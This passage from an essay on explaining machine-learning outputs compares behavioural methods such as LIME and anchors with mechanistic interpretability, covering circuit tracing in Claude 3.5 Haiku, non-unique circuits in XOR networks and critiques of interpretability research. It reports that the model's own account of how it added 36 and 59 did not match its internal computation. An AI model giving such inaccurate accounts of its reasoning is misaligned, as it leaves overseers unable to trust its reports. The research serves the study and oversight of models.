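Lewis argues in *Causal Explanation* that to explain an event is to provide some information about its causal history, which is a weaker requirement than premise 3. An anchor that names real causes and a diagram of a network's circuits would both meet it, though they would provide different information.

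But "some information" may be too weak a requirement. The philosopher Peter Railton similarly proposed that a statement explains an event if it reduces our uncertainty about the complete, ideal explanation. Railton recognised that, by this standard, we would partly explain a radioactive decay by saying that its ideal explanation contains more than 100 English words. A defender of behavioural explanations therefore has to say which causal information counts, and the usual answer is that it depends on the question being asked.

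### What, why, how and where

The neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels at which we can study an information-processing system. The computational level is about what the system does and why, the algorithmic level is about how it does it, and the implementational level is about the physical parts that carry out the steps. In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik applies these levels to machine learning and matches them to the people who deal with a model. His main example is a system that estimates the risk of lending to somebody.

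| Question | Marr's level | Who mainly asks it |
|---|---|---|
| What does the system do? | Computational | Bank tellers who enter the data |
| Why does it do that? | Computational | Staff who decide on the loan, applicants, people whose records trained the system, regulators |
| How does it do that? | Algorithmic | Software developers |
| Where does that happen? | Implementational | Developers and hardware engineers |

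Zednik uses "why" to mean which feature of the world the model's behaviour tracks. He illustrates this with an old and probably untrue story about a neural network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. All the friendly tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and all the enemy tanks under clouds, so the network classified the weather. Listing the label it gives each photograph answers the question "what", while pointing out that it responds to clouds answers the question "why". An officer deciding whether to shoot needs to know that it responds to clouds.

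Zednik places LIME at the computational level. LIME replaces a complicated input-output function with a simpler approximation, which can help answer both "what" and "why" questions. Anchors belong at the same level, since an anchor describes part of that function. Programs A and B are identical at the computational level but differ at the algorithmic level. Zednik concludes that several of the people in the table don't need to look inside the system.

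A critic could accept the whole table and still defend premise 3, because Zednik uses "why" to ask about the match between the model and the world, whereas premise 3 is about what produced an output. One could also say that Zednik has just decided to call computational-level answers explanations. But reserving the word for answers at the lower levels, as premise 3 does, is also a decision, and it needs a reason. Program B provides a reason in one kind of case, because "Which condition made it return 1?" is an ordinary causal question that can't be answered at the computational level.

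Zednik also mentions that models often learn features that people have no name for and wouldn't recognise. A rule about such features might predict the output perfectly without telling anyone what the model is responding to.

### False models that help people understand

LIME's linear model works quite differently from the network it explains and sometimes gives a different output, so critics make the separate complaint that it rationalises predictions without helping anybody understand them.

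One defence of LIME is that scientists often gain understanding from false models. The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates a gas's pressure and volume to its temperature by falsely assuming that molecules don't attract one another and take up no space. The van der Waals equation is more accurate because it drops these assumptions, but students who learn the simpler law still understand gases better than before. To explain why vampire bats feed hungry neighbours, biologists use a model in which the bat population is infinite and reproduces asexually. These assumptions are plainly false, but they remove complications that would hide how sharing benefits the bats in the long run.

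Philosophers call such deliberate falsehoods idealisations, and LIME arguably contains some. It sets weak influences to zero, which marks them as unimportant. It also ignores large changes to the input, which keeps attention on changes a loan applicant could realistically make.

Critics can accept that idealised models explain things but still deny that LIME's models are good ones. Physicists know fairly well when the gas law breaks down, but a reader of LIME's bar chart can't tell where the explanation stops applying. LIME and SHAP can also rank different features as most important for the same output, and it is hard to know which ranking is an idealisation and which is an error.

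The gas law also comes with a theory of molecules that shows why it roughly holds, while LIME's coefficients have no such theory. This reply assumes something like premise 3, because it suggests that the law explains only because of the underlying mechanism. But Robert Boyle published the relationship between pressure and volume in the 17th century, long before physicists had a good theory of molecules. People who think his law already explained why squeezing a gas raises its pressure should reject premise 3, while those who think it only described a regularity will probably think the same of anchors.

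This defence is less necessary for anchors than for LIME, because anchors don't replace the model with a different one. Their main idealisation is to present a rule with a few exceptions as if it had none.

### Behaviour as evidence about mechanisms

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) support mechanistic interpretability, which is research into how a network's internal parts produce its outputs, but they call the contrast between behavioural and mechanistic approaches "at best, misleading". Researchers who switch off part of a network usually look at the outputs to see what that part did. Behaviour also shows them what needs explaining, and the pattern of a model's mistakes can be evidence against some hypotheses about its mechanism.

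In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a shift of 3 turns A into D. *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry* (Holtzman and Tan, 2025) describes research in which a language model handled shifts of 1, 3 and 13, which are common on the internet, but did much worse with others. A program that counted along the alphabet would handle every shift equally well, so the researchers could be fairly confident, without looking inside the model, that it wasn't simply counting.

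Williams and colleagues also doubt that a system has a single mechanism for an explanation to describe. A neuron's firing can be one step in a mechanism of the brain, and it also has its own mechanism, which involves the opening and closing of channels in the cell. They think that no level is the uniquely mechanistic one and that researchers should choose a level to suit their purpose. The device with gates also has more than one level, since each gate is made of transistors. Premise 3 therefore needs to specify which mechanism an explanation must describe.

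Critics have a good answer to this, which is to ask for *some* account of the parts, in as much detail as the purpose requires. That still excludes anchors. Williams and colleagues want behavioural evidence because it helps researchers find mechanisms. They do not claim that describing behaviour is enough, and they say that a mechanistic explanation does more than describe regularities. The cipher results are evidence against one mechanism, but they do not show which one the model uses.

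Holtzman and Tan argue that prompting, which they define as interacting with a language model in ordinary language and observing the results, is a behavioural science in no way inferior to the study of a model's internals. They distinguish it from prompt engineering, in which people try wordings until something works. Scientific prompting tests a claim that could turn out to be false, for example that adding "let's think step by step" improves a model's score in mathematics. Holtzman and Tan regard changes to a prompt and changes to a network's activations as the same kind of causal intervention, made at different points in the system. They add that the only perfectly faithful explanation of an output is the entire computation, which everybody agrees is useless.

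Their best evidence is that many important discoveries about language models, such as the benefit of step-by-step reasoning, came from prompting. But a critic can reply that discovering what a model does is different from explaining it. "Because the prompt included 'think step by step'" may be a good answer to why a model solved a problem this time and not last time, but it doesn't explain why those words improve the score.

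Holtzman and Tan compare prompting to plant breeding, which produced better crops long before anyone understood genes. The comparison supports both sides. Breeders knew which crosses would produce which traits, and could correctly explain a tall crop by its tall parents. But they didn't know how height was inherited, and no record of crosses, however long, would have shown them a gene.

Holtzman and Tan largely agree with the critics on cases like the gates and the table. Small networks trained to add numbers as on a clock face, where 9 + 5 = 2, can learn at least two methods, which researchers nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". Holtzman and Tan accept that studying internals is better at detecting such differences. They would like researchers to use prompting to find puzzling behaviour and interpretability methods to work out what causes it.

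### An applicant, a developer and an auditor

If naming a cause can be enough to explain an output, premise 3 fails as a general rule, though answering some questions still requires describing the mechanism. Suppose a bank uses the three-input model, and an output of 1 means refusal. The inputs are a low income (x1), a new job (x2) and a missed payment (x3). The bank refuses anybody who has missed a payment or who has both a low income and a new job.

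An applicant with all three problems is refused and asks why. If the three problems are equally common and independent, the anchor with the greatest coverage is "missed payment". This is true but a poor guide to action, because an applicant who cleared up the missed payment would still be refused because of the other two problems. The applicant needs to know both sufficient reasons, or a counterfactual that changes the missed payment and one of the other problems. All of this is information about behaviour, and the applicant would have to do the same thing whether the bank ran Program A or Program B.

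The mechanism could matter to a complaint. Suppose that x3 means "born abroad". The complete set of rules shows that the bank refuses everyone born abroad, which is strong evidence of discrimination. But it doesn't show whether this applicant, whom the bank would have refused anyway, lost the loan because of their birthplace. Program A refused them for that reason, while Program B refused them without checking x3. An applicant might reasonably want to know which happened, and they can't find out without knowing the mechanism.

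A developer tracing a fault can also start with behaviour. A rule can show which applicants the fault affects, and sometimes that is enough to repair it. For example, once LIME had shown that a classifier recognised wolves by the snow, an obvious next step was to train it on huskies in snow and wolves on grass, which does not require knowing which units detect snow.

But if the bank's model starts to refuse everybody, the anchors don't show whether the cause is a jammed AND gate or wrong entries in the table, which need different repairs. Zednik argues more generally that developers can learn what needs to change by studying inputs, but normally need to know how the system works before they can make the change. He also expects changes to a system's internal steps to have much wider and more systematic effects than changes to its inputs.

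An auditor wants to know what the model will do with unfamiliar inputs. If the proof of a sufficient reason covers those inputs, the auditor can use the reason to predict the model's output without a description of the mechanism. But the auditor can't rely on a sufficient reason for inputs outside the range of its proof, or on an anchor for inputs outside the range of its samples.

Two models that give the same output on every familiar input may also differ on a new one. One version of Program A might check whether x1 equals 1, and another whether x1 is anything but 0. The two versions give the same output on all eight possible inputs and have the same anchors. Then the bank introduces a form that records an unknown income as 2. For an applicant with an unknown income, a new job and no missed payments, the first version approves the loan and the second refuses it.

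An auditor who tried a 2 would discover this with a single query, just as anyone who tried an unusual shift would discover the weakness of the model that seemed to understand ciphers. Knowing the mechanism helps most with inputs the auditor doesn't think to try. The difference between these two programs is visible in one line of code, but in a neural network the auditor would have to work out such a difference from the weights and internal state.

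## What examining internal state adds

Suppose we attach a meter to every wire in the gate version of the three-input model. Its OR gate receives the AND gate's output and x3. For the input (1, 1, 0), the meters read 1 for the AND gate and 0 for x3. The output of 1 therefore came through the AND gate, which outputs 1 only when x1 and x2 are both 1.

When x3 is nearly always 1, the anchor for this input is only "x1 = 1", which is misleading. The meter readings come from one run on one input, so they don't depend on how often x3 is 1.

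The readings also distinguish the gates from the eight-row lookup table, which queries can't do. But readings can mislead too. The table device reads row 7 or row 8 exactly when x1 and x2 are both 1. Somebody who recorded only the row number could work out "x1 and x2" from it, and might wrongly conclude that the device computes "x1 and x2" as a separate step. Changing a value inside the device is a safer test. If we force the AND gate to output 0 while the inputs stay at (1, 1, 0), the gate version returns 0, so its output depends on that gate.

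### Recording, removing and replacing

Researchers use much the same operations on neural networks. They record activations, remove components (ablation), or replace a component's activations with the ones it had on another input (activation patching). *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (Sawant and Krejčí, 2026) describes TransformerLens, an open-source library for doing all of this while a model such as GPT-2 runs. Researchers usually work in cycles, in which they divide the network into components, guess what each one does, test the guess against the model's behaviour, and revise it if it fails.

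A recording of a network's internal state may show more information than the network uses. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) points out that models can encode linguistic properties that their task doesn't require. Much of the human visual system also carries information about the kind of object a person is looking at, but only some of that activity predicts how they will categorise it.

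Removing a component can show that the output depends on it, but an unchanged output is hard to interpret. For the input (1, 1, 1), the OR gate receives two 1s, so cutting either wire alone doesn't affect the output. Testing the wires one at a time would suggest that neither matters. Similarly, when researchers ablate attention heads in language models, later components partly compensate, by an amount that varies from input to input.

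A large effect can also be misleading. Hu and colleagues describe experiments on zebra finches in which suddenly silencing one brain region immediately disrupted singing, but birds with permanent damage to the same region recovered their song. The sudden silencing had also disturbed other circuits that receive signals from the region, so it didn't isolate what the region itself does.

Replacing activations can test a more specific claim about what a component contributes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic. The model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have memorised a similar sentence or first worked out that Dallas is in Texas. The researchers found features for Texas, which are patterns of internal activity that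 correspond to that concept. They also found features for California by running the prompt with "Oakland" instead of "Dallas". When they suppressed the Texas features and switched on the California ones in the original prompt, the model answered "Sacramento".

An anchor for "Austin" would probably contain "capital", "state" and "Dallas". It couldn't include "Texas", which isn't in the prompt, and it would be just as precise for a model that had memorised the sentence. The experiment shows that a representation of Texas affects the answer. It doesn't completely rule out memorisation, and Lindsey and colleagues think the model uses a shortcut alongside the two-step route.

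### How a language model adds 36 and 59

Individual neurons in Claude 3.5 Haiku mostly respond to mixtures of unrelated things, so Lindsey and colleagues trained a more readable replacement for part of the model. The replacement has 30 million features, only a few of which are active at once, and people can label many of them by reading the texts that activate them. For each prompt, the researchers draw a graph of which features promoted which others, and group related features by hand. The graph describes the replacement, so they test its main predictions by changing the features' activity in the original model. They finalize the labels and groups before they see the test results.

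For the prompt "calc: 36+59=", the graph shows parallel pathways. In one, which works with rough sizes, features for adding something near 36 to something near 60 activate a feature for a sum near 92. In another, which works only with final digits, features for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 activate a feature for a sum ending in 5. The only number near 92 that ends in 5 is 95, which is the model's answer.

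Suppose we look for an anchor instead, using sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. A rule that explains the complete answer has to fix all four digits, because changing any one of them changes the sum, and we learn very little from such a rule. If we only want to explain why the answer ends in 5, the rule "the first number ends in 6 and the second ends in 9" has a coverage of one in a hundred and a precision of 1, as long as the model adds correctly.

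This rule closely resembles the final-digit pathway, but it also holds for a computer that adds in binary and has no step for decimal digits. The resemblance is therefore not evidence that the model handles final digits separately.

The researchers also asked the model how it had got 95. Its answer described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, and then add the tens. The graph shows a different method. Lindsey and colleagues checked that the same addition features were active in this longer conversation, so the model hadn't switched methods. They suggest that it learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a different process.

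The rule, the pathways and the model's own account all fit an answer of 95. Mistakes might help distinguish the two methods. Forgetting to carry the 1 gives 85, whereas a poor estimate of the size could make the answer ten too high or ten too low. But a model that rarely gets two-digit sums wrong provides little such evidence.

Some of the same features were also active in text with no explicit addition problem. In one list of references, the model had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Adding 36 to 1959, the year before the journal's founding, gives 1995. When the researchers replaced the features for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" with features for "ends in 9 plus ends in 9", the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998.

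An anchor for "1995" would probably consist of the journal and the volume number, and a reader might reasonably assume that the model had memorised the reference. The internal evidence suggests that the model calculated the year, in which case it might also correctly date volumes it had never seen. The same evidence also connects two outputs, a sum and a citation, that anchors would explain separately.

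### Circuits are sufficient sets too

A circuit is a subset of a network's units and connections that links the inputs to the output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, give the usual measure of how well a circuit reproduces the model's behaviour:

circuit error = 1 − (1/n) Σ 1[S(x) = g(x)]

Here g is the whole model, S is the model with everything outside the circuit removed, and the sum runs over n test inputs. The share of matching outputs plays much the same role as an anchor's precision. An anchor fixes part of the input and lets the rest vary, while a circuit keeps part of the model and removes the rest. In each case, the part we fix or keep is sufficient if the output stays the same.

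Circuits therefore raise many of the same questions as anchors, and the gate device shows how much depends on the choice of inputs. If we remove the AND gate by setting its output to 0, the remaining circuit returns x3. When each feature is 1 half the time, this circuit matches the full device on 87.5 per cent of inputs. Under the distribution that gave us the misleading anchor "x1 = 1", where x3 is 1 in 92 per cent of inputs, it matches on 98 per cent and would pass a threshold of 95 per cent. The circuit is still misleading, because it leaves out the gate that produced the output for (1, 1, 0).

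Researchers also have to choose what replaces the removed parts, just as the anchor search needs replacements for the words it leaves free. Hu and colleagues note that the results of activation patching can vary with this choice and with how researchers score the output. The whole network is always a circuit with no error, just as a rule that fixes every feature is correct but useless, so researchers prefer small circuits. A stricter threshold can require more components.

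### Eighty-five circuits in one small network

Méloux and colleagues tested whether these standards identify a single explanation. They trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three units each, so they could try every possible circuit. They found 85 that computed XOR perfectly.

They then tried to interpret the units in each circuit as logic gates. A single unit can have several interpretations. Suppose its activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 1 when both are. If we count any activation above 0.3 as "true", the unit computes "x1 or x2". If we count only activations above 0.7, it computes "x1 and x2". An interpretation is valid if it also fits the units before and after it. Each circuit had about 536 valid interpretations on average, and there were 45,543 in total.

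The researchers also worked in the opposite direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for units that carry out its steps. For example, one can compute XOR as "at least one input is 1, but not both", or as "x1 is 1 and x2 is not, or x2 is 1 and x1 is not". To test a match, they replaced activations and checked whether the output changed as it would under the algorithm. Both algorithms they tried matched the network perfectly, with a total of 159 perfect ways to assign the steps to units.

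Larger networks had more explanations. When the researchers increased the width of the hidden layers from two units to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. No network in that experiment had exactly one. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, at least up to four gates, perhaps because they had less spare capacity.

In a network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s, researchers found 3,209 working circuits in the last few layers alone. Joining any of these to all of the earlier layers gives a working circuit for the complete network, so the complete network has at least as many.

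These counts may exaggerate the disagreement. Two circuits count separately even if they differ only by a connection that does nothing, and there are only four combinations of inputs to get right, apart from some added noise. However, Méloux and colleagues report that choosing the simplest or sparsest explanation still didn't single one out. Their method also missed any interpretation that spreads one gate across several units.

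The 85 circuits don't contradict one another if we claim only that each is sufficient. Similarly, the university applicant with all four facts in their favour had three minimal sufficient reasons for admission, and all three were true. The circuits conflict only if someone claims that one particular circuit is how the network computes XOR, which is the kind of claim critics of anchors want from an explanation.

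One response is to accept several explanations, as long as they predict the model's behaviour and help people control it. Méloux and colleagues also discuss a stricter standard, under which researchers must show that each component they leave out has no causal effect. This standard would reject the circuit without the AND gate, because removing that gate changes the output for (1, 1, 0).

Explanations of larger models may be more stable than these results suggest. Hu and colleagues cite research in which a circuit's algorithm stayed fairly consistent as models were trained or made larger, even though different components came to perform its steps. If so, we may be able to identify the steps without finding a unique location for each. But the XOR network was compatible with two different algorithms, so we can't assume this.

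### What a recording or an intervention supports

In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers often claim more than their evidence supports. Following Judea Pearl, they distinguish observations, interventions and counterfactuals, and illustrate the difference with a language model that refuses harmful requests.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it does not support |
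|---|---|---|
| A layer's activations predict refusals | We can read refusal from this layer | This layer computes refusal |
| Replacing the activations changes how often the model refuses | This layer affects refusals under the tested conditions | This is the refusal mechanism, or the effect extends to new kinds of attack |
| A certain change would have made the model refuse one prompt that it answered | The claim about that prompt | The same claim about other prompts |

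The evidence for a circuit usually comes from intervening on the model. Researchers remove the circuit, show that the model's behaviour changes on the prompts they tested, and then describe the circuit as the key part of the mechanism. Joshi and colleagues object that this experiment doesn't rule out other circuits that would also fit the results.

The claim that counterfactuals are largely unverifiable without controlled data seems too strong when researchers can make the change in question. Unlike a doctor, who can't go back and withhold a drug from the same patient, an engineer can run the same prompt again with one activation altered. Lindsey and colleagues did this when they replaced a model's internal representation of Texas with that of California. Verification is harder when nobody knows which activations to alter. For example, if the sentiment and topic of texts always change together,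 the data can't show which internal pattern represents sentiment alone.

Joshi and colleagues compare this to two iron filings, one of which is magnetised. A magnet reveals which one it is, though looking at them or weighing them does not. Similarly, a recording reveals the difference between the gates and the table. Each new way of interacting with a model can rule out more mechanisms, but several may still fit.

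Combining interventions can rule out more than making them separately. Hu and colleagues describe research on mice that had to wait before making a movement. During the wait, activity on both sides of a brain region predicted the movement. When researchers briefly silenced one side, its activity soon recovered, but when they silenced both, the activity didn't recover by the end of the wait. Each side could therefore maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Similarly, cutting both wires to the OR gate at once changes the output for (1, 1, 1), which shows that each was backing up the other.

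### Access, time and coverage

Tracing a circuit takes far more work than finding an anchor, and fewer people can do it.

| | Anchor | Circuit tracing |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Outputs for chosen inputs | Weights and activations |
| Preparation | Choose a perturbation distribution | Train a replacement with up to 30 million features |
| Effort for one output | Seconds or minutes of computing | A few hours of a person's time |
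| Typical disappointment | The rule covers almost no other inputs | The graph doesn't show how the model got its answer |

Anthropic's estimate of a few hours applies to prompts of only tens of words. Modern models can write thousands of words of reasoning before they answer, and the company says it would need better methods, and perhaps help from AI, to study reasoning of that length.

Lindsey and colleagues say their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. This doesn't mean they can explain a quarter of the model's behaviour, because they chose which prompts to try, and even their successful examples capture only a small fraction of the mechanisms involved. The cases they published are successes, which they describe as a biased sample.

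An outsider couldn't have repeated the addition study on Claude 3.5 Haiku, because Anthropic hasn't published the model's weights. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) announced software that produces similar graphs for popular models with public weights. A regulator or customer who has only a model's outputs can't use this software, but may be able to compute an anchor.

### The case against looking for mechanisms

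Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025), in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*, think that mechanistic interpretability has produced too little for the money and talent it has received. They point out that meteorologists don't forecast the weather by tracking individual molecules. A large AI model is also a complex system with huge numbers of weak connections, and it may contain no sequence of steps that a person could follow.

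They also argue from size. The weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while a person can keep perhaps a paragraph in mind. If a paragraph could describe what the model does, the model probably wouldn't need to be so big. A short description has to leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones. *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* describes a general version of this worry, that faithful explanations of more complex systems become too complex to be useful.

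Hendrycks and Hiscott also argue from the field's record. In 2023, researchers at DeepMind spent months finding components of Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, that seemed to be involved in one task. The components did less well when the task's format changed slightly. Many researchers later placed their hopes in sparse autoencoders, which represent a model's activations as a small number of active features. These did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and DeepMind made the work a lower priority. Hendrycks and Hiscott conclude that the returns from interpretability have been "roughly nonexistent".

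The argument from size is convincing against any attempt to summarise a whole model in a paragraph. It is weaker against the addition study, which explains one output at a time, as an anchor does. But tracing how the model adds 36 + 59 doesn't establish that it adds every other pair of numbers the same way, so the study could still miss unusual cases. Anchors have the same problem, because a thousand samples can miss rare exceptions to a rule.

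In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract and understand. They also want explanations of a model's mechanism to be falsifiable, so that a failed prediction counts against them. The Chinchilla result could then count as a successful test, because it showed that the proposed explanation was incomplete, although an engineer who needed a complete explanation would still not have one.

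The record also looks better if it includes the addition study, which Hendrycks and Hiscott don't discuss, though it appeared two months before their article. Its researchers predicted the effects of changing a model's internal features and found that the model's account of its own method was wrong. Such findings don't necessarily make models safer. Barez and colleagues, who are much more sympathetic to the field, say it isn't clear that current methods can deal with the failures that behavioural tests miss. A commenter in the forum thread *SAE vs. RepE* remains excited about finding a model's features automatically, but regards sparse autoencoders as just one of several tools for doing it.

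Hendrycks and Hiscott favour representation engineering, which Hendrycks has worked on. Researchers using this method look for patterns of activity across many neurons that correspond to traits such as honesty, and strengthen or weaken those patterns. This also requires access to internal state, so Hendrycks and Hiscott aren't recommending a return to inputs and outputs. They disagree with circuit researchers about which level to study, preferring large patterns to individual neurons and circuits.

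Even that division isn't very sharp. In a comment below the article, a reader describes a small study in which removing individual features from a language model usually had almost no effect. Of five groups of features that tended to be active together, three had effects two to seven times as large as the best single feature. A comment is weak evidence, but Lindsey and colleagues also change features in groups, as they did with a whole cluster in their Texas experiment.

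### Rules about internal values

Researchers can also use rules about inputs to describe a model's internal state. To find out what each addition feature did, Lindsey and colleagues ran the model on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 and plotted when the feature was active. One feature responded when one number ended in 6 and the other in 9. This is effectively an if-then rule that predicts the feature's activity, rather than the model's output, from the input. We could calculate its precision and coverage without sampling error because the researchers tried every sum.

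By itself, such a rule shows only when a feature is active. Joshi and colleagues make the same point about automatically generated descriptions of features, which may predict a feature's activity well without showing what the feature causes. In the *Polymer* experiment, changing the "6 plus 9" features produced a different year, which is evidence of what those features cause.

A rule's conditions can also include internal values. For the gate device, "if the AND gate outputs 1, the device returns 1" has the same precision and coverage as the anchor "x1 = 1 and x2 = 1". But we can test this rule, unlike the anchor, by forcing the AND gate to output 1 when x1 and x2 are both 0. The device still returns 1. We can't state the rule for the table device, so it distinguishes two models that have identical anchors.

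Barez and colleagues mention research from the 1990s that extracted rules from internal state by turning recurrent neural networks into finite-state automata, which are explicit lists of states and rules for moving between them. A simple example is the drinks machine that keeps track only of whether it holds an unspent quarter. Sawant and Krejčí connect current research on circuits with similar attempts to translate a network's representations into logical rules that a computer can run. Such rules would be easier to check than a graph of features, though they could misdescribe the network, as LORE's decision trees sometimes do.

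Internal evidence can also help people decide when to believe a model's explanation of itself. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a case of a pregnant woman with high blood pressure, a headache and pain on the right side of her abdomen, and asked which other symptom a doctor should check for. The model suggested visual disturbances. An anchor could only have listed facts from the case, such as the pregnancy and the blood pressure. These facts had activated the model's internal features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that the prompt didn't mention. When the researchers suppressed those features, the model instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a gallbladder or bile duct problem.

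The model's written rationale also mentioned preeclampsia, so in this case it matched the internal evidence, unlike the model's equally plausible explanation of how it added 36 and 59.
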